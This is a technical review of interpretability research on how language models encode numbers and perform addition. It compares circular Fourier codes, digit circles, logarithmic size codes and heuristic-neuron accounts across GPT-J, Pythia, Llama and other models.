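Mistakes are not a good way to decide between the two accounts, because even a general algorithm can fail when a network carries it out imprecisely. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers to addition problems, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was failing to carry. In that case, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they were not. They concluded that the model probably builds the code of the sum correctly but makes mistakes when it converts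 the code into an answer, where the circles barely separate numbers that are 10 apart.

Nikankin and colleagues also traced errors in Llama 3 8B to weak support for the right answer, so the errors don't clearly favour either account.

Switching off single neurons can't distinguish the two accounts either, because removing a neuron subtracts the same output vector whether it belongs to a bag of heuristics or to an algorithm. The accounts differ on how the neurons are related. Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as unrelated, in which case a full description would be a long list of separate rules. If the neurons carry out an algorithm, a much shorter description should be enough, because a neuron's period and its position on the circle would determine most of what it does.

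The 28 neurons in Llama are evidence for the shorter description of one important step. Neurons with the same period write to the same circle, and different groups write in directions at right angles to each other, so each group can do its own small addition without interfering with the others. But many of the heuristic neurons in the closely related Llama 3 8B are in the late layers that convert the result into an answer, and Feucht and colleagues did not study how those layers do this. The neurons there could read the circles in an equally orderly way, or much of the bag of heuristics could be in those layers.

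Researchers could test this view on GPT-J, because both Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark have analysed its neurons. They could fit the formula of lines and waves to every neuron with a heuristic label, using operands well above 100. If the heuristics take the circles as input, the formula should fit well for neurons that detect last digits and remainders after division by 2, 5 or 10. Neurons that detect ranges should need the line or periods longer than 100. If the formula can't describe a large group of important neurons, that would support Nikankin and colleagues' claim that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism.

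## Whether different models represent numbers in the same way

Both accounts of addition depend on how a model represents numbers before it calculates anything. Most of the detailed evidence on these representations comes from GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can compare representations across many more models, now ranging from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, because they only need the vectors for individual numbers and don't have to trace a calculation.

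### The same periods almost everywhere

Fu and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the number embeddings of many systems and found that waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in all of them. The systems included transformers, such as GPT-2, Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and language models with different designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM. They also included GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a vector based on the words around it and cannot calculate.

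The same waves appear in how often numbers occur in text. The researchers counted how often each number occurs in a large collection of web text, took the Fourier transform of the counts, and found peaks at the same periods, presumably because people write round numbers more often than nearby numbers. Embeddings that encoded only how common each number is would therefore have these waves too.

Strong waves don't guarantee a usable code, as the LSTM showed. A simple example from the paper explains why. Suppose that the embedding of $n$ is a single value:

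$$e(n)=A\,(n \bmod 10)+B\left\lfloor \frac{n}{10}\right\rfloor$$

The first term depends on the last digit and the second on the remaining digits. With $A=5$ and $B=0.03$, all numbers up to 999 that end in 3 lie between 15 and 18, and those that end in 4 lie between 20 and 23, so a linear probe can easily separate them. With $B=31$, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 lie at 15, 46 and 77, while 4, 14 and 24 lie at 20, 51 and 82. The last digits now alternate along the line, so no linear probe can do much better than guessing. The waves that repeat every 10 are still equally strong in both cases, because $B$ shifts the average for each last digit by the same amount.

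Real embeddings have many dimensions, and a probe can look for the direction $v$ that separates the groups best. It does so by maximising

$$\frac{v^{\top}S_B\,v}{v^{\top}S_W\,v}$$

where $S_B$ measures the spread between the group averages and $S_W$ the spread within the groups. The strength of the waves determines only the total of $S_B$. In the LSTM, the best ratio was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer trained on the same text.

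### What a usable code depends on

To find out when a usable code forms, Fu and colleagues trained their own models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, varying the data, the design and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). They then trained linear probes to read the remainder of a number after division by $T$, and scored them on held-out numbers with

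$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. The table gives scores for the last digit ($T=10$) in a transformer after different changes to its training.

| Change to training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible at once | 77.2 |
| Only 64 tokens visible at once | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers visible at once | 53.0 |
| At most 1 number visible at once | 45.0 |
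| Only 2 tokens visible at once | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random, keeping only overall frequencies | about 0 |

The waves were nearly identical in all these models, including the last one, which could learn only how common each number is. The usable part of the code comes from the words and other numbers that appear near each number, and neither source alone is enough to reach the full score.

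The network's design and optimizer also affect the score. The transformer scored 85 with the Muon optimizer and 72 with AdamW. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two recent designs that process text with a running memory, scored between 70 and 80. The LSTM scored near zero with both 4 and 12 layers. Adding a residual stream like a transformer's raised its score to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd or even.

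### Why long sums force a circular code

A model can also acquire the code from arithmetic alone, but only if the tokenizer splits the numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from a random start on nothing but addition. In one version the numbers had up to nine digits, which the Llama 3 tokenizer splits into groups of three. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are matching groups of the two operands, the model has to produce

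$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000$$

where $\gamma_i$ is 1 if the group to the right carries and 0 otherwise. For instance, 700 and 600 give the token 300 and a carry. Every output token is thus the result of a sum that wraps around at 1,000, which is the kind of problem that suits circles. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, so a position on those circles stays correct when the sum wraps. These models also use the same matrix to read and write tokens, so what they need at the output shapes the number embeddings directly. With either optimizer, the probes for 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

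In the other version, both operands and the sum were below 1,000, so each was one token and no sum wrapped. Nothing in such data favours periods that divide 1,000, and the probes stayed near chance. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-2-XL, trained from scratch on short sums, learned no short waves. The result of training depended on the optimizer and the random start. One network trained with AdamW learned to solve unseen sums, while another with a different start never did.

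The two versions differ in both the length of the numbers and how they are split into tokens. To separate these effects, Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit sums with two tokenizers. The network that received the numbers in groups of three digits developed the code, and the one that received most of them as single tokens did not.

The number base also determines the periods. Networks trained on sums in base 15 learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10, while those trained in base 16 learned none. The researchers think this is because 10 and 15 are products of different primes, which lets a network split the problem into smaller independent ones, whereas 16 is a power of 2. That explanation is tentative, since odd and even numbers are just as easy to define in base 16 as in base 10.

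Short sums would not have required the single-token models in the circuit studies to represent numbers on circles, so the models probably learned this representation from ordinary text. Longer numbers in that text may have helped.

### How the code varies with size

Fu and colleagues ran the same probes on the number embeddings of eight pretrained models. All eight scored at least 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. The scores for other divisors differ much more:

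| Model | Parameters | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | −4 | −9 | −7 | 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | −10 | −13 | −9 | 99 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3 billion | 34 | −7 | −3 | 100 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99 | 6 | 31 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 74 | −10 | −1 | 100 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 7 billion | 49 | −8 | 3 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 100 | −10 | 11 | 100 |
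| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 99 | 84 | 92 | 100 |

Every model, including the smallest, has the decimal part of the code. In the three Llama models, information about divisibility by 3 becomes steadily easier to read as size increases, and only DeepSeek-V3 has much information about remainders after division by 7. Larger models therefore seem to extend the number code that smaller ones have. But size can't be the only cause, because Mamba 2.8B does much better on remainders after division by 3 than the larger Falcon-Mamba 7B, and DeepSeek-V3 is the only model in the table above 8 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues did not alter the codes of these eight models to see whether their answers changed, so this evidence is not causal.

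A stricter test is to recover the exact number. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, attempted this for models of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, from 1 billion to roughly 70 billion parameters. An ordinary classifier can't be tested on new numbers here, because each number has only one embedding. They therefore built a probe that constructs a template for every number from fixed waves:

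$$f_{\sin}(x)=(W_{out}S)^{\top}(W_{in}x)$$

Here $x$ is an embedding, $W_{in}$ compresses it to 100 dimensions, and $S$ contains sines and cosines of each number from 0 to 999 at many frequencies. $W_{out}$ turns these into templates, and the probe outputs the number whose template best matches the compressed embedding. Since the sines and cosines define a template for every number, the probe can identify numbers that were not in its training set.

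This probe was nearly perfect on almost all the models. It did better than three alternatives designed for embeddings that encode a number's value along a line, its logarithm, or its binary digits. It recovered nothing from random vectors or from embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers, so its flexibility doesn't explain its success.

The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose number embeddings have little regular wave structure. Size alone can't explain this, because the waves are clear in Llama 3 70B and in OLMo 2 13B. The 32B model still adds more accurately than the smaller OLMo 2 models. On sums of two numbers below 500, the family's error rate falls from 22% at 1 billion parameters to 1.1% at 7 billion, 0.2% at 13 billion and 0.05% at 32 billion.

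Kadlčík and colleagues also ran a small causal test on Llama 3 1B. The probe decoded only four of the model's number embeddings incorrectly, those for 0, 4, 977 and 999. When they adjusted these four embeddings to fit the wave pattern, the error rate on additions involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. The model seems to use the pattern, but four tokens in one small model are limited evidence about other numbers or models.

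*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, measured how closely the codes match. It compared the distances between number embeddings in eight models from the same three families. If the codes match and 10 is closer to 20 than to 17 in one model, for example, the same should be true in another. For every pair of models, the distances agreed better for numbers than for a random sample of other tokens. The models also had the same 63 strongest frequencies, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose 63 as the largest number at which all the models agreed perfectly. Random tokens still agreed less well at that cut-off.

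The code also persists through the network. In six models, a probe trained on all layers but one could usually read numbers from the remaining layer with nearly 100% accuracy, except at the first and last layers. To test whether later layers can use an answer in this form, Štefánik and colleagues took problems that three of the models had answered incorrectly. They blended the vector in an upper layer with an artificial one that the probe read as the right answer. At best, this corrected 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. Because the intervention supplies the answer, it does not show how a model would calculate it. The study left out models above 30 billion parameters, so its claim that the code is almost universal does not cover OLMo 2 32B, the known exception.

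### Separate circles for separate digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) argue instead that a model has one circle for each decimal digit and stores 375 as a 3, a 7 and a 5. They began with addition errors, finding that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers differed from the right one by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, often not the last. OpenAI's GPT-4o made similar errors on sums of 15 numbers.

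They then trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that map digit $t$ in base $b$ to a point on a circle:

$$\text{circle}_b(t)=\left[\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right]$$

From layer 3 on, the base-10 probes recovered every digit of a held-out number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Probes using most other bases were right less than 20% of the time. A probe that placed all values up to 2,000 on a single circle was right less than 1% of the time, as expected when neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart. Llama's tokenizer keeps numbers below 1,000 whole and Mistral's splits them into digits, yet within a few layers both models represent numbers in much the same way.

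To test whether the circles affect the output, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the two directions of one digit's circle at layer 3. This moves the digit to the opposite side of the circle, so reversing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a number close to it in about half. A comparable change along a straight line of values succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore influence the output, but they had to be enlarged 19-fold for the test. The low rate of exact success also suggests that the model gets some information about the number from elsewhere.

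The digit code and the helix are harder to tell apart than they seem. A circle for the last digit is the same as the circle of period 10. On a circle of period 100, the numbers 70 to 79 lie between 252° and 284.4°, and a small rotation brings them all within 16.2° of the mark for 7. A digit probe rounds to the nearest mark, which is correct for errors of up to 18°, so it could recover the tens digit even if the model has no separate code for it. The probe would work best in base 10 because the digits correspond to periods of 10, 100 and 1,000.

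The reversal test could distinguish between the two descriptions. If digits have independent circles, changing 75 to 25 should leave the 3 unchanged and give 325. If the circles are smooth and overlap, 325 and 425 are equally far from 375 and should be about equally likely. Levy and Geva report how often the model gave the first answer but not how often it gave the second.

### Codes for size

Other studies describe number vectors mainly in terms of the number's size. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) argues that values lie along a straight line. Its causal test checked whether pushing the vector along that line made the model's answer larger, which it did in up to 73% of cases. Together with Levy and Geva's comparison, this result suggests that moving a vector along such a line can make an answer larger or smaller but can't specify an exact number.

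*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) instead reports a compressed scale, on which equal steps mean equal ratios, so 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) decoded the logarithm of a number from Mistral 7B almost perfectly on artificial examples ($R^2$ above 0.998), even when the examples mixed ordinary decimals with scientific notation. On numbers in research papers, $R^2$ was 0.51 and the median error was 19% of the number's value, which is accurate enough for an estimate but not for exact addition. Neither finding shows that the models use the information researchers can decode.

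Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared distances between vectors to test whether models represent numbers on a linear or a compressed scale. The main tests covered Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In Llama's best-fitting layers, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distance, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14 to 32%. Cacioli suggests that linear probes still succeed because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

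However, the numbers in this experiment were a poor choice for finding circles. Of the 26 values, 17 are 10 or more, and all of these except 15 end in 0. Most of the values therefore share one position on the circle of period 10, so their distances can't reveal how the model encodes last digits. The result is compatible with a helix whose linear part is compressed over a wide range of values. Kantamneni and Tegmark would have had little chance of noticing this compression, because they fitted the helix to numbers below 100 in most of their work.

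Cacioli also changed the vectors along the direction that encodes size. In an early layer, this affected comparisons between numbers 4.1 times as much as changes in random directions did. In later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. Although both models also ordered durations and distances on a logarithmic scale internally, they did no better than chance when asked which of two durations or distances was larger.

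### From a shared code to a shared algorithm

The decimal circles appear in both small and large models, with at least one exception. This suggests, but does not establish, that the models also add in the same way. Later layers can only use the information they receive, and a representation that already separates last digits makes some methods of addition much easier to learn than others. Similar networks that start from similar representations might well learn similar methods.

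Fu and colleagues have some evidence that the circular code helps models learn addition. They further trained two of their 300-million-parameter models on six-digit and nine-digit addition. One had been trained on normal text, and the other on text with every number replaced by a random one. The model trained on normal text learned much faster. But the random replacement had also removed everything else a model could learn about numbers from text, so the circles may not explain the whole difference.

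The main weakness of the inference is that models could share a code simply because they are trained on similar text, written by people who count in tens. Such text is enough to produce the code before a model can add. GloVe and FastText have the same waves without any layers for calculation, and word2vec, a similar method, scored 29 for the last digit when Fu and colleagues trained it on the same text as their transformers. The compressed size code may have a similar origin. In six million whole numbers from web text, Cacioli found that frequency falls steadily as numbers get larger, and a system that represents common values more precisely would spread small numbers further apart. Fu and colleagues compare the similarity between models to convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals develop similar eyes because they face similar conditions.

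Bayes' rule makes the problem explicit. Let "same" mean that a small and a large model add by one algorithm, and "different" that they don't:

$$\frac{P(\text{same}\mid\text{shared code})}{P(\text{different}\mid\text{shared code})}=\frac{P(\text{shared code}\mid\text{same})}{P(\text{shared code}\mid\text{different})}\times\frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}$$

If nearly every transformer trained on ordinary text develops the decimal circles, both probabilities in the first fraction on the right are close to 1, so finding the circles in another model hardly changes the odds, however large the model is. The toy networks that used Clock and Pizza show that the second possibility occurs, since both methods start from numbers on circles.

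A model's representation of numbers can also contain information that the model doesn't use for addition. The embeddings of Llama 3 8B encode remainders after division by 3 almost perfectly. Yet the only periods that Feucht and colleagues reliably found in Llama 3.1 8B during addition were ones that divide 100, which excludes 3. So the greater variety of remainders in DeepSeek-V3's embeddings doesn't imply that it adds by a richer method than a small model does.

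A model that adds well without the circular code would be stronger evidence, because it would show that models don't all use the same circular algorithm. OLMo 2 32B is the obvious candidate, but its irregular embeddings don't show that it lacks the code in later layers. The helix in GPT-J fits much better after the first layer than before it, so OLMo's early layers could also build circles that its embeddings lack. Running Štefánik and colleagues' probe on every layer of OLMo would test this. If circles appeared before the operands reached the last position, OLMo could still add as the other models do. If they never appeared, OLMo would have to add by some other method.

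## Whether size explains the differences between GPT-J, Pythia and Llama

GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B get most sums of numbers up to 300 wrong, while Llama 3 8B gets nearly all of them right. Two findings suggest that the mechanism may differ as well. The circular code for the answer fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than the older models, and switching off heuristic neurons has a stronger effect in Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 8B is hardly larger than Pythia 6.9B, so something other than size must account for much of the difference.

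### What else changed between the models

| | GPT-J | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 billion | 6.9 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 0.4 trillion | 0.3 trillion | about 15 trillion | about 15 trillion |
| Training compute (operations) | $1.4\times10^{22}$ | $1.2\times10^{22}$ | $7\times10^{23}$ | $6\times10^{24}$ |
| Largest number in one token | 361 or 520 | 520 or 557 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
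| MLP | simple | simple | gated | gated |
| Attention | standard | standard | grouped | grouped |

The exact token count for Pythia is 299.9 billion, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues report in *Pythia* (2023). The counts for GPT-J and Llama 3 are rounded figures from the models' developers. The compute estimates use a common rule of thumb:

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about twice as many operations when training adjusts the parameters.

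Llama 3 8B has only 1.2 times as many parameters as Pythia 6.9B but received an estimated 58 times as much training compute. Nearly all of the difference in compute comes from the amount of training text, which was about 43 tokens per parameter for Pythia and nearly 1,900 for Llama 3 8B. The two models also differ in their data, tokenizer, MLPs and attention, so comparing them gives very little evidence about the effect of size.

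GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B are much more alike. Their developers trained both on the Pile, a public collection of English text, with similar amounts of compute. Biderman and colleagues also gave Pythia GPT-J's parallel design, in which the attention and MLP parts of a layer work on the same input. In Llama, the MLP works on the vector after attention has updated it, so it can use an operand that attention has just brought in. In GPT-J and Pythia, only MLPs in later layers can use that operand.

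The two Llama 3 models are the only pair that differs mainly in size. The 70B model has about nine times as many parameters as the 8B model, but Meta trained both on about the same amount of text, and they use the same tokenizer and the same kinds of components.

### Accuracy by operation

Nikankin and colleagues gave all four models bare prompts such as "226 - 68 =", with operands from 0 to 300 and answers that fit in one token:

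| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |

The models' average scores are misleading. The 70B model averages 88% and the 8B model 95%, although the 70B model is at least as good at every operation except division. The averages match a weighting of each operation by its number of possible prompts. With operands up to 300, there are about 90,000 additions and as many divisions, but only about 5,800 multiplications with a result of at most 1,000. The 70B model's loss in division therefore lowers its average much more than its large gain in multiplication raises it.

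Division is also a poor measure of ability here, because the correct answer is the whole-number part of the quotient, which is 0 in half of the problems. A model that always answered 0 would score 50%, which is why GPT-J and Pythia seem to divide much better than they subtract. Nikankin and colleagues don't explain the 70B model's low score. The prompt's wording may be the cause, since "÷" doesn't normally mean division with the remainder dropped.

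The two Llama 3 models are equally accurate on addition, the operation whose mechanism researchers have studied most closely, even though one is nine times the size of the other. Comparing them therefore can't reveal how the mechanism changes as a model gets better at adding. Multiplication would be more informative, because accuracy rises from 84% in the smaller model to 99% in the larger one.

### Why GPT-J scores 23% in one study and 80.5% in another

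Kantamneni and Tegmark measured much higher accuracy on addition for the two older models:

| Model | Operands 0 to 99, with an instruction | Operands 0 to 300, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 80.5% | 23% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 77.2% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B / Llama 3 8B | 98.0% | 97% |

The range of numbers could explain the whole gap. In the wider range, only about one in nine additions has both operands below 100. If GPT-J solved 80.5% of those, it would need to solve only about 16% of the rest to score 23% overall. By the same calculation, Pythia would need to solve 24% of the rest. Such a steep decline is plausible because all three models in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study struggled more with larger operands.

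*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* shows the effect of range more directly, because it kept the prompt the same. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model with 20 billion parameters, solved 97% of additions with numbers and results up to 99 but only 79% of those with numbers up to 520. The correct answer emerged in the model's internal predictions as early as layer 26 of 44 on small sums, but around layers 35 to 40 on large ones. Studies of two-digit and three-digit sums may therefore find different things even in the same model, which could explain part of the disagreement between the Clock and heuristics accounts.

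The prompt also affects accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark got much worse results with bare sums, so they put "Output ONLY a number." before each sum for GPT-J and Pythia, and "The following is a correct addition problem." for Llama. Even with the instruction, GPT-J gave a number in only slightly more than half of the cases it got wrong. Leaving out the cases where it didn't give a number raises its accuracy to as much as 89%. A model that responds to "37+58=" with a word may have failed to recognise the task, or may have computed 95 but not written it.

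The tokenizer may also lower GPT-J's score on the wider range. Almost 30% of the additions in that range have results between 361 and 520, the two limits that the studies give for GPT-J's single-token numbers. If GPT-J normally splits some of those answers into two tokens, a single-token test would count them as wrong.

The order of the two older models changes between the studies. GPT-J is slightly better on small sums and Pythia on the wider range, and neither is consistently better at the other operations. It makes sense to treat them as weak models of about equal ability, as we would expect from their similar training.

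### Size compared with training in older models

Earlier tests of behaviour also suggest that size explains only part of a model's arithmetic ability. In *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gave many models of the time 401 problems, from sums below 10 to logarithms and long expressions with brackets. The table compares a model of about 7 billion parameters in each family with the largest they tested.

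| Family | Smaller model | Accuracy | Largest model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | 6.7B | 34.4% | 120B | 45.1% |
| GPT-J and GPT-NeoX | 6B | 27.2% | 20B | 35.4% |
| LLaMA | 7B | 22.0% | 65B | 28.4% |
| OPT | 6.7B | 14.5% | 175B | 21.7% |
| Bloom | 7.1B | 7.2% | 176B | 20.2% |

The largest model in each family does best, by 6 to 13 percentage points. But the smaller models differ from one another by as much as 27 points, although they are all about the same size. GPT-J did better than the largest OPT model, which has almost 30 times as many parameters. Yuan and colleagues suggest that Galactica did well because its training data contained a lot of LaTeX, which scientists use to write formulas.

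Each figure is a model's score with its best prompt, and the choice of prompt could matter as much as size or family. LLaMA 65B scored 28.4% with the LaTeX command that opens an equation, but 4.7% with "Calculate:". The models could also write out steps before answering, so the scores don't measure arithmetic within one forward pass. But they show that one can't infer a model's arithmetic ability from its number of parameters.

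GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, is an even clearer example of a model that was large enough to learn addition but had not learned it well. It solved only 8% of the small additions that GPT-NeoX-20B solved almost perfectly. After Zhou and colleagues trained it further on addition, it solved 99.7% of sums of numbers up to 260.

### Whether gated MLPs change the code of the answer

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a helix for $a+b$ could replace the vector at the last position in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It worked less well in Llama than in the other two models, which surprised them because helices for the operands worked well in Llama. They took the result as a sign that Llama may use additional algorithms and suggested that its gated MLPs might be responsible, but they did not test this idea.

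Comparing the three models can't isolate the cause, because Llama, the only one with gated MLPs, also had far more training and uses a different tokenizer and grouped attention. Any of these could affect the fit. If gating is the cause, the difference comes from a design choice made before training rather than from greater ability, and a small or badly trained model with gates should differ from GPT-J in the same way.

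The reasoning also has a gap. Gates supply the multiplication that the Clock needs, so they should change how a model computes the sum from the operands, but not necessarily how it represents the sum afterwards. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B fit this expectation, because they make some use of the gates but still write the sum onto circles.

A simpler explanation for the weak fit is that the helix lacked some of Llama's circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark used periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, chosen by studying GPT-J. Feucht and colleagues also found circles with periods of 20 and 50 in Llama. A helix without these two circles would miss part of how Llama represents the answer, even if Llama added exactly as GPT-J does. Helices with the same four periods worked well for Llama's operands, so for this explanation to hold, the missing circles would have to matter more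 for the sum. Researchers could check this by adding the two periods and repeating the test.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's second argument for a modified algorithm is that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues show for Llama 3 8B look unlike those in GPT-J. But the plots show different quantities. The GPT-J plots show each neuron's input before the non-linear function, for operands up to 99, while the Llama plots show the neuron's activation after gating, for operands up to 300. Cutting off the lower part of a smooth wave, as a neuron does, can make it look like a sharp rule, so some of the contrast would appear even if the neurons were alike. Nikankin and colleagues also applied their heuristic labels to GPT-J, and removing the labelled neurons reduced its accuracy, as it did in Llama.

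A proper test of gating would need models in which MLP type doesn't track training and ability. GPT-NeoX-20B has simple MLPs and adds fairly well, while Llama 3.2 1B has gated MLPs and is much smaller. If gating weakens the answer's helix, the helix should fit well in GPT-NeoX-20B and poorly in Llama 3.2 1B. The opposite result would suggest another cause.

### Stronger effects in Llama 3 70B

Nikankin and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama 3 70B and found the same general layout and very similar results to those for the 8B model. Removing the heuristic neurons that match a problem had a stronger effect in the 70B model than in GPT-J and Pythia. The researchers suggest that the larger model has a "more sophisticated" bag of heuristics, perhaps because of both its size and its more modern training.

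The results suggest that training and design matter more than size in explaining how these models differ. The 70B Llama model is most similar to the 8B Llama model, which is about one-ninth its size but had similar training. It differs more from GPT-J and Pythia, which are close to the 8B model in size but had much less training. However, two older models and two newer ones are too few to separate the causes.

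It is also unclear what a stronger effect implies about the mechanism. Losing a few heuristics did more damage in the 70B model, although a more developed bag of heuristics might support each answer with more of them and so reduce the damage. One possible reason is that neurons in the 70B model are more specialised, so the labels identify more accurately which ones matter for a given problem. A model in which each neuron did one part of an organised procedure could behave in the same way.

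The number of neurons removed complicates the comparison further. In the experiments on Pythia's training, the researchers removed up to 25 neurons per layer. If they counted per layer in the other models too, the totals differ widely, because the models have different numbers of middle and late layers:

| Model | Layers included | Neurons removed at 25 per layer | Share of neurons in those layers |
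|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 11 | 275 | 0.15% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 18 | 450 | 0.15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 400 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41 | 1,025 | 0.09% |

The 70B model would lose almost four times as many neurons as GPT-J, but a smaller share of its total. The stronger effect is unsurprising given the number of neurons removed, but more impressive given the share. A fairer comparison would remove enough neurons to cause the same loss of accuracy in each model, then measure how specific the damage is.

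The models were also tested on different problems, because each was given only those it could solve. For GPT-J and Pythia, these were a minority of additions and very few subtractions. They may be unusually easy problems, or the models may answer them with little confidence. In either case, the effect of removing neurons would depend on the problems as well as on the mechanism.

The 70B results are good evidence that the general layout stays the same across a large increase in size within one family. To find out whether the neurons also follow the same algorithm, researchers would have to look for the circles of the sum in the 70B model, because the heuristic labels can't show whether a neuron follows a strict rule or a wave.

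### Attention type and the shape of circuits

Llama 3 also differs from the older models in how its attention heads work. In standard attention, each head has its own queries and keys, which determine the positions it attends to, and its own values, which determine what it copies. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model runs. If $r$ heads share each set, head $i$ computes

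$$\text{Attn}_i=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_iK_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\right)V_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $d_{head}$ is the size of a head, and $\lfloor i/r\rfloor$ is the number of the group. Llama 3 8B has 32 heads and eight sets of keys and values, so $r$ is 4.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that this choice affects circuits more than size does. The study compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped attention. The models had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recall facts. For each task, Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance fell by 80%. The table shows how many heads had to be removed.

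| Model | Recipient | Repeated sequence | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ from each other far more than models of different sizes within either family do. But Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, so attention type may not be the cause. Part of the contrast also comes from the study's counting method, because removing one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 affects six or seven heads at once, whereas a removal in Pythia affects one head.

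The results for facts are particularly unstable. The table uses only facts that all the models in a family can recall. When Venkatesh tested Pythia 6.9B on all the facts it could recall, four removals were enough instead of 93. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, Venkatesh reports one removal in the table but eight in the text. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the crucial heads are in the first layer, so removing them might disrupt how the model processes the whole input, not just how it recalls facts.

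None of the three tasks involves arithmetic, but the idea fits some findings about arithmetic. Six heads are enough for addition in Llama 3 8B, while Kantamneni and Tegmark needed 20 in GPT-J. The operands also reach the last position within two layers in Llama, compared with seven or eight in GPT-J and Pythia. But the two head counts were measured differently, and multiplication takes 20 heads even in Llama 3 8B, so the number depends on the task as well as on the type of attention.

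Nikankin and colleagues list 20 heads that Llama 3 8B uses for multiplication. Among these heads are 12 pairs in which both heads are in the same layer. Six of these pairs also share keys and values, whereas only about one would by chance. This suggests that grouped attention influences which heads work together in arithmetic, although the count is small and covers one operation in one model. Any such influence would be on how the model moves numbers to the last position, not on what the MLPs do with them there.

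### A model that can add and one that cannot

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* compares a stronger model, GPT-NeoX-20B, with a weaker one, GPT-2 XL, more directly, by reading off their predictions after every attention block and MLP. In GPT-NeoX, numbers receive 87% to 99% of the probability after attention in layers 9, 12, 14 and 21. Each operand becomes the top prediction after some attention block in just under half of the problems, but neither appears among the top predictions after any MLP. The researchers conclude that attention brings in the numbers and the MLPs combine them.

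In GPT-2 XL, the predictions after attention and after MLPs are similar, and the operands appear after both. The top prediction moves towards the right size in the middle and later layers, then away from it near the end. The researchers see the lack of distinct roles for attention and MLPs as a likely reason the model fails.

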